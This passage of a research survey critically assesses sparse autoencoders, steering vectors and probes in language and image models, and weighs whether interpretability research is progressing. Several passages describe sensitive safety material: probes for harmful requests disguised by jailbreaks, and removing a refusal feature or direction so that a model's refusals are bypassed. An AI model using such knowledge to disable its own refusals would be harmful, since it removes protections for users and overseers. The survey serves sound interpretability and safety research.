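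The curve's advantage is partly built in, because it passes through the average activations for the intermediate days, where natural outputs are likely. The experiment is still good evidence that straight-line steering can take a model through states it handles badly. But both paths end at the average activation for the target, so a test that moves an activation exactly there gets the same result by either path. The experiment is therefore most relevant to steering that stops short of the target, overshoots it, or adds the same vector to activations that start in different places.

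Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the known problems of linear steering come from assuming the wrong geometry. Their experiments don't yet establish this for a concept like urgency. They studied concepts whose order was known in advance and measured only the next word, and they list refusal and other abstract concepts as future work. For urgency, researchers could average activations over cases that call for waiting, seeing a doctor tomorrow, going to hospital today and calling an ambulance. If steering along a curve through those averages worked where a straight line had failed, a prediction of the off-distribution explanation would have succeeded. Fitting the curve to natural activations would also restrict the flexible maps that Sutter's team warned about.

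### Erasing concepts from images

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) studied four ways of using SAEs to stop an image generator from drawing an object, such as a horse. All four find the object's features and push them strongly in the negative direction.

The researchers compared the lengths of the altered activations with those of unmodified ones. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, 44.7% to 100% of the activations fell outside the normal range at the median intervention strength. Cassano and colleagues then used another model to look for visual artefacts, which it found in 43% to 61% of the altered images and 1% or 2% of the unmodified ones. Weaker interventions caused less damage but left some of the objects in the picture.

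Cassano and colleagues then tested a repair. They used the SAE only to find the parts of the image that contained the object, and replaced the activations there with activations from elsewhere in the same image. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for steering and the figure after it is for replacement:

| Method | Activations outside normal range when steered | Images with artefacts | Objects erased |
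|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.3% | 57.0% → 16.3% | 87.2% → 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 44.7% | 49.8% → 15.5% | 94.7% → 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 99.5% | 43.1% → 22.5% | 78.1% → 94.0% |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 100% | 61.0% → 8.0% | 13.9% → 14.4% |

The experiment tests successes as well as failures. An object counted as erased if a classifier no longer recognised it, so pictures ruined by steering could have inflated the high scores for SAeUron and SAEmnesia. Those scores fell by only two or three points when the images were far cleaner, so ruined pictures probably do not explain most of the successes.

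For SDXL Turbo, steering clearly failed, and every altered activation was outside the normal range. But replacement hardly improved erasure, so unnatural activations were probably not the main reason for the failure. They may have been the main reason for G-SAE, where replacement raised erasure by 16 points. However, replacement also covered neighbouring parts of the image and may have worked better for that reason.

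The share of unusual activations also predicted the damage poorly. G-SAE had more than twice SAEmnesia's share but fewer images with artefacts. The automatic judge may have distorted that comparison. On a sample of 150 images, human judges found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's steered images, while the automatic judge found them in only 39.5%.

Cassano and colleagues' claim that replacement guarantees natural activations is too strong. Each replacement is natural in its original place, but moving it may create a combination the model never encounters, such as a patch of sky in the middle of a field.

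### What to measure before blaming unnatural activations

A researcher who wants to use the off-distribution explanation should first compare the altered activations with natural ones from similar inputs, using the differences among natural activations as a baseline. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) reports such a check for another set of interventions on image models, counting the activation values that fall outside the range covering 99.8% of normal values. The paper's own steering method put 0.42% of values outside that range, compared with 0.22% without steering. If that method failed, these figures would give little support for blaming extreme values.

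The same paper warns that checking each dimension separately can miss unnatural combinations. In the disc example, (r, r) would pass, because each coordinate is within its normal range. Researchers therefore also need a joint measure, such as the distance to the nearest natural activations.

The researchers then have to show that the divergence matters. Grant and colleagues propose isolating the part of an altered activation that nearby natural activations cannot account for, and adding only that part to a range of other natural activations. If the outputs barely change, the divergence is probably harmless and does not explain the failure. If the outputs do change, the researchers still need to find out whether the divergence hid the effect they were looking for.

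As a positive control, researchers could steer the same model towards refusal, at the same layer, until its activations are as far from natural ones as they were in the failed urgency test. Matching this distance is better than matching α, because steering with two different vectors at the same α can leave activations at very different distances from natural ones. If refusal still responds normally, distance alone is unlikely to have hidden an effect on urgency. Steering with random vectors that move activations equally far would show how often a shift of that size produces the same effect.

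The most direct test is to repeat the failed experiment with more natural activations. For urgency, researchers could patch in the whole activation from an urgent case, or steer through averages of real cases. If the effect appears and recurs on new cases, they have good evidence that unnatural activations caused the original failure. If it does not appear, they can no longer attribute the original failure to unnatural activations without explaining why the more natural test failed too.

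## Benchmarks and the superposition explanation

If steering for urgency fails even when activations stay close to natural ones, researchers can still attribute the failure to features that overlap with their direction. In superposition, adding a vector for urgency also changes any features whose directions overlap with it. Researchers who give this explanation reject A2 (isolation). The explanation also led to a risky prediction that if overlap makes probes and steering vectors worse, separating the features should improve both.

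### What a cosine of 0.3 does

Suppose a model stores urgency along v₁ and emotional distress along v₂, where both are unit vectors and v₁·v₂ = 0.3. Adding αv₁ raises the reading along v₁ by α and the reading along v₂ by 0.3α. The distress reading therefore rises by 1.5 when α = 5 and by 2.4 when α = 8. If distress readings below 2 have no effect on later layers, the weaker edit affects only urgency. The stronger edit also makes the model respond as if the patient were distressed, so the model may write a comforting reply instead of recommending an ambulance.

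This overlap can explain why researchers damage the output before they reach a strength that works, but it doesn't explain a complete null result, because the urgency reading still rises by the full amount.

A contaminated vector causes more trouble. Suppose the urgent messages in the training examples exceed the others by 1 in urgency and by 2 in distress. The difference of means is then v₁ + 2v₂, which has a length of √6.2, or about 2.49. If researchers scale it to length 1 and add it at a strength of 8, the urgency reading rises by 8 × 1.6/2.49 ≈ 5.1 and the distress reading by 8 × 2.3/2.49 ≈ 7.4, so they are steering more towards distress than urgency.

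Researchers who know about the neighbour can subtract its overlap with v₁. The vector v₁ − 0.3v₂ has a dot product of 0.91 with v₁ and 0 with v₂, so steering along it keeps 91% of the effect on urgency without affecting distress. Researchers can therefore test the explanation directly by naming the overlapping feature, measuring the cosine, subtracting the overlap and predicting that steering will now work on new cases.

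A cosine of 0.3 is large, though. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02, so steering along one at a strength of 8 would change the reading along the other by only about 0.17. Many small overlaps could add up, but a single neighbour is likely to matter only if its direction is unusually close, which may be the case for related features. Researchers usually don't know which neighbours are that close, and they hoped SAEs would find them.

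### From toy models to feature dictionaries

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When each feature was rarely active, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that a nonlinear readout can suppress the interference between features in such a network because the interference is rare and small. If language models also represent features this way, a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions might recover them.

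The first SAE results were encouraging. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* how researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found features with simple meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Anthropic later found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model and used it to make a chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge.

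These results confirmed that SAE features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they are weaker evidence for superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several features even when the features' directions are all at right angles, if those directions don't line up with the neurons. An SAE might separate those features too.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers couldn't check SAE features against them. From early 2025, several groups instead tested SAEs on practical tasks and compared them with simpler methods.

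### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models at two layers each. It used 500 concepts per layer, all taken from published labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. The supervised methods instead learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it.

Each steered model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each concept, using five of the instructions, and scored the method on the other five. They also measured how well most of the methods detected the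 concepts in text:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Rank-one fine-tuning (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe's weights | 0.098 | 0.940 |

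The comparison with the difference of means counts most against the prediction. Contamination should harm a difference of means more than an SAE feature, but the difference of means steered better.

Rank-one fine-tuning trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make the model produce it. It scored more than three times as high as the SAE features at the same layers, so steering along one direction can work there, and the SAE features failed for some other reason. The training used 144 examples and no dictionary. The higher score doesn't show that the trained direction was a purer version of the model's own feature, because Wang and Veitch's experiments showed that a trained edit can produce a behaviour at places that have no special connection with that behaviour.

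Wu and colleagues blamed the poor SAE results partly on the feature labels. A language model had written these labels from the text that activated each feature, and they often described particular words and missed more abstract concepts. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples of each concept to pick a better feature for it, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. If bad labels caused the poor steering, choosing features that detect the concept better was not enough to fix it.

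### Probing for harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs could help detect harmful user requests, even when the user had added a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals). They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to pick up the important concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. An ordinary probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it seemed more likely to learn those patterns and fail on unfamiliar prompts.

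The team trained probes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the request in capital letters.

The results were the opposite of what they had expected. The ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

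This was partly because the SAE had lost relevant information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues then faced a Duhem problem of their own. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. The SAE might also have learned the right features badly, missed some of them, or represented the accidental patterns just as well as the real ones. They suspected a mixture of these causes. The task was also too easy for the ordinary probe, so the SAE probes had almost no room to beat it, but the experiment could still show if they did worse, and they did. These results and similar findings elsewhere led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

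### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, so they also tested probes with as few as two training examples, with classes of very unequal size, and with up to half the training labels flipped at random. On eight tasks they changed the test data, for instance by translating it.

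To avoid exaggerating the value of SAEs by reporting only the best of many SAE probes, the researchers imagined someone who uses validation data to choose among five ordinary kinds of probe. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the chosen probe did better on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, validation data favored the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not help with scarce data or unequal classes either. Where validation data would have been misleading, the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression. SAE probes did no better with flipped labels and did worse on the changed test data.

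In one failure, an SAE feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. So the feature was easy to interpret but narrower than the concept the task required. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a similar problem with features for whether a question is answerable, which transferred inconsistently from one kind of question to another.

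Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier result in favour of SAEs. Probes that used only the last token's SAE features beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use features from every token, this rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too, the SAE probes won on 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team, describes a repeated pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared when the team tried hard to find a strong alternative.

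Probing may be a poor test of whether SAE features are real. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use the same information and learn to correct for some of the overlap between features. The poor results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that SAEs improve probing, but weaker evidence against superposition.

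### Choosing better features for steering

The first replies to these results kept the SAEs and changed how researchers chose features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model produce certain words. For example, strong steering along a feature that responds to "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary", instead of writing about the concept.

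The output score is used to find features that affect the model's output. It measures how likely the model becomes to produce a feature's associated words when that feature alone is turned up on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Computing it takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. Features with a high output score rarely had a high score for responding to their associated words in the input, which helps explain why labels based on input were a poor guide to steering.

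Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores from the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in Arad and colleagues' rerun, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features in the rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Rank-one fine-tuning, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
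| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they filtered anything. At layer 31, the score rose by 0.330 in total, and 0.247 of that came from rerunning the test. They suggest that the different instructions they sampled or an unstable judge might explain the gain from rerunning. They also applied the edit differently from AxBench. The filter itself multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

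The comparison with rank-one fine-tuning is also uneven. The filtered score covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the score for rank-one fine-tuning covers all the concepts. If the concepts that passed were easier to produce, every method might have scored higher on them. Scoring the other methods on the same subset would have shown whether they did.

Later studies support selecting features, but not the output score as the best way to select them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token, which raised steering scores in all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to judge each feature from evidence about both its input and its output. Averaged over filters of different strictness on Gemma-2-2B, this method scored 30.5% higher than the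 output score and 23.2% higher than no filter. If both percentages use the same measure, the output score did about 6% worse than no filter.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each SAE feature's activity predicted each tag, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA fine-tuning but below prompting.

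This rescue was more impressive than a simple complaint about labels, because Wu and colleagues had suggested in advance that better labels might raise the SAE scores, and Jørgensen and Hansen tested the idea on a layer and four forums they had not used to develop their method. They also found that filtering features by output score helped only a little, since features that predicted a tag usually steered the model towards it anyway. This surprised them, because a feature that detects a topic need not cause the model to write about it.

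However, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the task. AxBench gives each method a concept to produce, whereas they let the SAE's best matches determine the concepts. Prompting also scored higher with their labels, so their concepts were probably easier, and the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, and state that AxBench used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so the two studies may not have differed much in this respect.

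This result shows that many SAE features can steer a model towards the topics they detect. It is less useful to researchers who need to steer towards urgency and find no matching feature.

### Training on better data

The missing feature may have been too rare in the SAE's training data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this with refusal, which Arditi and colleagues had already shown can be controlled with a single direction. Kissane's team trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one was trained on web text and the other on chatbot conversations.

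The researchers measured how many features each SAE needed to rebuild the refusal direction. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The chat feature responded at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Removing it from the model's activations bypassed refusals slightly more often than removing the original refusal direction. The closest feature in the web-text SAE responded more generally to mentions of harm, and removing it worked less well.

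The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations from web text. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so an SAE with a limited number of features gains little by using one to represent them. They tested only one small model and trained one SAE per dataset, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

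This experiment is a good reason not to conclude that a model lacks a feature just because an SAE lacks it. The web-text SAE had no clean feature for refusal, even though the model had a direction for it. The triage study's SAE had far less training data than either SAE in this experiment, so its failure is even weaker evidence about what Qwen represents.

But on the harder task, the harmful-intent test, the DeepMind team closed only about half of the gap with the ordinary probe by fine-tuning its SAEs on chat data. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better. The idea that the training data was at fault was testable, and these results only partly supported it.

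### Newer designs

Researchers have also blamed the design of the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer ones seemed to do slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between SAEs.

The newest of the eight was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains a small dictionary inside a series of larger ones, so that its first entries represent broad features and later ones details. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design did best or nearly best on several tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. It also reduced absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover.

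*Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) shows how much results can depend on the benchmark. Its new SAE design beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers and both levels of sparsity. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the same SAEs were only marginally better than older ones. A researcher who had seen only the SAEBench results might have concluded that better dictionaries had begun to improve probes.

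*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also casts doubt on what such scores measure. It tested SAEs in which random numbers permanently replaced part of what the SAE would normally learn. In probing tests that used five features at a time, these SAEs scored only 3% to 8% below fully trained ones. If an SAE with random parts can do nearly as well, a good score is weak evidence that the SAE has found the features the model uses.

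### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that the benchmarks tested the wrong use. Detecting harmful intent and steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge both begin with a concept the researcher has already chosen. There are many good methods for that, including asking the model. SAEs offer a long list of candidate concepts, which is more useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

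In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the features that best predicted how much attention each headline got, and had a language model describe those features. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful.

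A second example comes from research into how a language model writes rhyming verse. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers then intervened on these features, and the results supported this interpretation.

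Errors also matter less in this kind of work than in a probe or steering vector, where they harm the result. A feature that misses half of the relevant headlines can still suggest the right hypothesis, which researchers can then test without the SAE by labeling the headlines directly.

This defence is a retreat from the original promise of SAEs. Researchers who want to test whether a model uses urgency have already named the concept, and Peng and colleagues give them no reason to expect an SAE to succeed where an ordinary direction failed. The defence also can't explain away a failed urgency test. It is less of a retreat as an account of what SAEs are for, since finding features without labels was part of their appeal from the start.

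It also makes a new prediction, that SAEs should beat other methods at finding things researchers did not think to look for. The headline and rhyming studies are weak confirmation of this, because Peng and colleagues used them to draw the distinction. Movva also worked on the headline study. Later successes are better evidence. Peng and colleagues cite work from December 2025 in which SAEs helped find differences between versions of a model, but they do not say how other methods would have done on the same task.

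The existing comparisons are mixed. Smith and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature for question marks that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they doubted that they would have found this with linear probes alone. They fixed the problem before training the probes that outperformed the SAE, so the SAE improved the probes' results. In another dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that AI-written texts usually ended in a full stop, while human-written ones often ended in a space. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over other text and looking at what activated it most. SAEs may still be more convenient, because one dictionary can point to many possible problems at once, while a probe gives a single direction.

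The distinction also has exceptions. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs sometimes work well with known concepts, and cite as an example SAeUron, the image-erasing method that left artefacts in 57% of the pictures Cassano and colleagues examined. If successes and failures with known concepts are both compatible with the defence, only results on discovery can count against it. In a fair test, two groups of researchers would have the same amount of time to find several flaws hidden in a dataset or a model, one group using an SAE and the other using the best alternatives.

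Even a clear success would need careful interpretation. The SAE in the headline study helped researchers learn about readers, and for that purpose its features didn't have to match anything a language model uses to produce its answers. The rhyming study supports a claim about the model itself because the researchers also intervened on the model.

### What a high score leaves open

A benchmark can show which method performs best under fixed rules. On AxBench's concepts, with its judge and its two models, prompting beat every kind of steering, and SAE features did worse than a difference of means. Researchers who need to control a model can use that result whatever explains it. But prompting won without identifying any direction inside the model, so a method can control a model well without finding real features.

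Features that score well may not be the same from one SAE to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data but with different random starting values. In one case, where each SAE had 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared. A later paper, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), makes this less worrying. It reports that the unstable features contributed little to the reconstructions and tended to fall within the same small subspaces each time. Different SAEs may therefore be describing the same subspace with different axes. That would support the claim that the model stores something in the subspace, but not that one particular axis is the model's own feature.

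Researchers can check features directly only when they have put those features in the data themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from a known list of features. The best SAE detected those features with an F1 score (a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.88, while supervised linear probes reached 0.974. This gap comes from the SAEs themselves, since the labels are exact and the data contain every feature being tested. It resembles the gap that Kantamneni and colleagues found in real models.

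*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to test the benchmarks. The test includes deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one that returns the exact features, so a benchmark that fails to rank the perfect one above the damaged ones is not measuring what it should. This is a positive control for the benchmark. However, the artificial activations are sums of feature directions by design, so even a perfect result could not show that a language model's activations are built the same way.

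## The field's record: progressive or degenerating?

None of the explanations that researchers gave for the poor SAE results settles whether the field as a whole is progressing. Lakatos would judge the whole series of changes by whether it kept predicting new facts that turned out to be true. To apply his test, we need to know which claims researchers held fixed while they changed the rest.

### The hard core

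Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out three claims about neural networks, based mostly on their study of an image classifier called InceptionV1:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

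They wrote that if the third claim turned out to be false, it would not be "completely fatal" to their research. That makes the first two claims the hard core and the third part of the protective belt.

Olah and colleagues offered the claims both as descriptions of networks and as advice on how to understand them. Although the descriptions could be false, almost no experiment would force a defender to give up the advice. If researchers find no meaningful features in one layer, the defender can still recommend looking in the next.

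Claims about particular circuits are much easier to test. Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. They also gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. For instance, as they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set all the weights by hand to build curve detectors that behaved much like the originals.

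It is harder to say what would count against the general claim that features correspond to directions, partly because researchers mean different things by it. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch describes setting out to learn whether the claim is true, but soon having to work out what it means. Veitch counts at least three meanings in the literature.

### Widening the claim to circles

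Engels and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week on a circle. This challenged the first claim, because a circle needs two dimensions and a direction has only one. According to a summary published by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles as the basic unit of computation in arithmetic with days and months.

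Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The usual definition of a linear representation, Olah wrote, had mixed up two ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah gave up the first idea and kept the second, which has two parts:

- Addition: the model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- Scaling: a feature becomes stronger or weaker as its vector becomes longer or shorter.

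If networks did not work like this, Olah wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board".

The new definition is not empty, because it excludes some possible codes. On the circle used earlier, Tuesday was at about (0.62, 0.78), so a Tuesday of half the strength should be at (0.31, 0.39), in the same direction but half as far from the centre. If researchers found it at a different angle, the scaling condition would have failed. Onion codes fail this condition because halving 4.72 gives 2.36, which stores the digits 2, 3 and 6 instead of a weaker 4, 7 and 2.

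The definition still leaves some room to rescue the claim. Olah suggests treating a circle as an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one for each point. But every activation lies in some direction from the centre, so finding a direction for Tuesday does not by itself show that Tuesday is a one-dimensional feature. Olah also allows a constant to shift the zero point, so researchers would need to fix the centre before testing whether features shrink towards it.

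Giving up one-dimensionality weakened the claim, and Lakatos would count that as progress only if the new version also predicted something new. The new version has had some success in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments with curved steering, although they tested the path from one day to another, not whether a weaker day lies closer to the centre. The change was also less of an afterthought than it looks, because *Toy Models of Superposition* had promised an appendix on multidimensional features in 2022, though the appendix never appeared.

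### The strong feature hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepted that networks represent some things as directions. Smith criticised the more ambitious hypothesis that they represent everything this way, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If the hypothesis is true, a long enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely. Smith suspected that many research plans assumed the hypothesis even when the researchers would not defend it outright.

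A longer catalogue of features can be a worse explanation. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. An SAE with at least nine entries might learn all nine combinations, such as "red circle", instead of the six directions the model uses. With enough entries, it could learn one for every example in its training data.

Smith also doubted that a model needs a direction for every piece of knowledge. A chess program can move its knights correctly without containing a statement of how knights move, because the rule may be implicit in many small computations. Even if the program did look up such a statement, some other part would have to apply it, and eventually some part must work without looking up a further statement.

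This bears on a rescue Olah proposed in the same Anthropic update. An SAE with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the company's Claude model also had information about small coffee shops there. Olah inferred that at least 100 times as many features, or more than a billion, remained to be found, and compared them to dark matter. Many might be too rare for any SAE to detect.

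If Smith is right, some of these missing features may not exist. Researchers can test the rarity explanation for moderately rare features by training an SAE on text where they are common, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusal. But if a feature is too rare for any SAE to learn, failing to find it can't count against the claim that it exists.

In a later comment, Lewis Smith wrote that the essay should have been worded more confidently, because the chess argument was probably always fatal to the strong hypothesis. The chess argument does less damage to the hard core, because Olah and colleagues had claimed that weights connect features into circuits, so the rule for knights could be in the weights without its own feature. The argument mainly undermines the plan to understand a model by listing its features.

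Smith also pointed out that someone might rescue the hypothesis from a counterexample by adopting a vaguer definition of "feature", and called this a common move.

### Four changes and what they predicted

The table lists the field's main changes of approach. The attribution graphs in the third row are diagrams of how features influenced one another while a model processed a single prompt.

| Change | What failed | What researchers did instead | New prediction | Result |
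|---|---|---|---|---|
| From neurons to superposition | Some neurons responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars | Looked for features in directions spread over many neurons | Networks store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely active | Confirmed in small trained networks; less direct evidence in language models |
| From superposition to dictionaries | Researchers could not read overlapping features from the neurons | Trained SAEs to separate them | SAEs find features that people can interpret, and these improve probes and steering | Interpretable features: confirmed. Better probes and steering: mostly not |
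| From dictionaries to attribution graphs | A dictionary lists features without showing how one leads to another | Traced the influence of features on one another | Changing a feature partway along a traced path changes the later steps as expected | Confirmed in selected cases, such as the planning of rhymes |
| From single directions to multidimensional features | Days of the week lay on a circle | Allowed a feature to occupy a plane or a curve | Steering along the curve works better than steering in a straight line | Confirmed for ordered concepts such as days and ages |

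The move to superposition was progressive, and it followed a plan. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The team called this superposition in 2020 and hoped that researchers could "unfold" mixed neurons into pure features, which is roughly what SAEs later tried to do. So SAEs were not invented to excuse a failure, and the programme had led people to expect their early successes.

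The record after that is worse, since dictionaries mostly failed to improve probes and steering vectors. The strong hypothesis also implies that large, well-tuned SAEs should converge on one true set of features. In 2024 Lewis Smith knew of no evidence that they did, even in toy models. Paulo and Belrose later found low overlap between SAEs, which also counts against the hypothesis.

Attribution graphs are harder to judge because the best-known evidence consists of striking examples. Researchers could test the method better by choosing 100 prompts in advance and reporting how often their interventions on the traced features worked.

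The weaker claim, that networks represent many things as directions or planes, has a progressive record. Its successes include the refusal direction, the Othello board and the circle representing the days of the week. The claim that a catalogue of features will explain a whole model has done much worse, and since 2024 its supporters have mostly defended SAEs for narrower purposes.

### The public dispute

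Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of work had produced little of practical use. They also compared AI models to other complex systems, which people often cannot reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They recommended working from the top down, studying and controlling a model's overall representations instead of reconstructing its circuits.

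The first argument resembles a charge of degeneration, but a programme can predict new facts without producing anything useful. The rhyme-planning result was a discovery even if nobody has a use for it. The second argument more directly threatens the goal of understanding a whole model. It is still compatible with the hard core, because each circuit might be understandable on its own even if a billion of them together are not. The top-down methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer aren't a complete rival in Lakatos's sense, because they usually steer along directions too.

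Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He pointed to the features and circuits that researchers had found, and to an exercise in which teams looked for a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

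Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome, but critics can check a goal with a date. Checking it would be easier if he had specified which problems count and what detection rate is reliable. The planted-flaw test is stronger evidence that the tools are useful than it is for the hard core, because a tool can lead investigators to a flaw without identifying the model's true features.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who co-wrote AxBench, also defended the field against its sceptics in 2025. The AxBench results suggest one reason not to judge the field by SAEs alone. A single trained direction, which also works on a model's activations, steered far better than the SAE features did.

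### The pragmatic turn

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for AI safety and judges its methods by their results on measurable tasks.

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they needed. Some new designs did better on these measures, but the team could not tell whether or how a smaller error helped it understand a model. It learned more from trying SAEs on tasks, including the failed attempt to build a more robust probe for harmful intent.

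The DeepMind team lists self-repair, superposition and the remaining errors in SAE reconstructions among its reasons for lowering its ambitions. A researcher might cite the same problems to excuse a failed test, but the team treats them as obstacles that may not go away.

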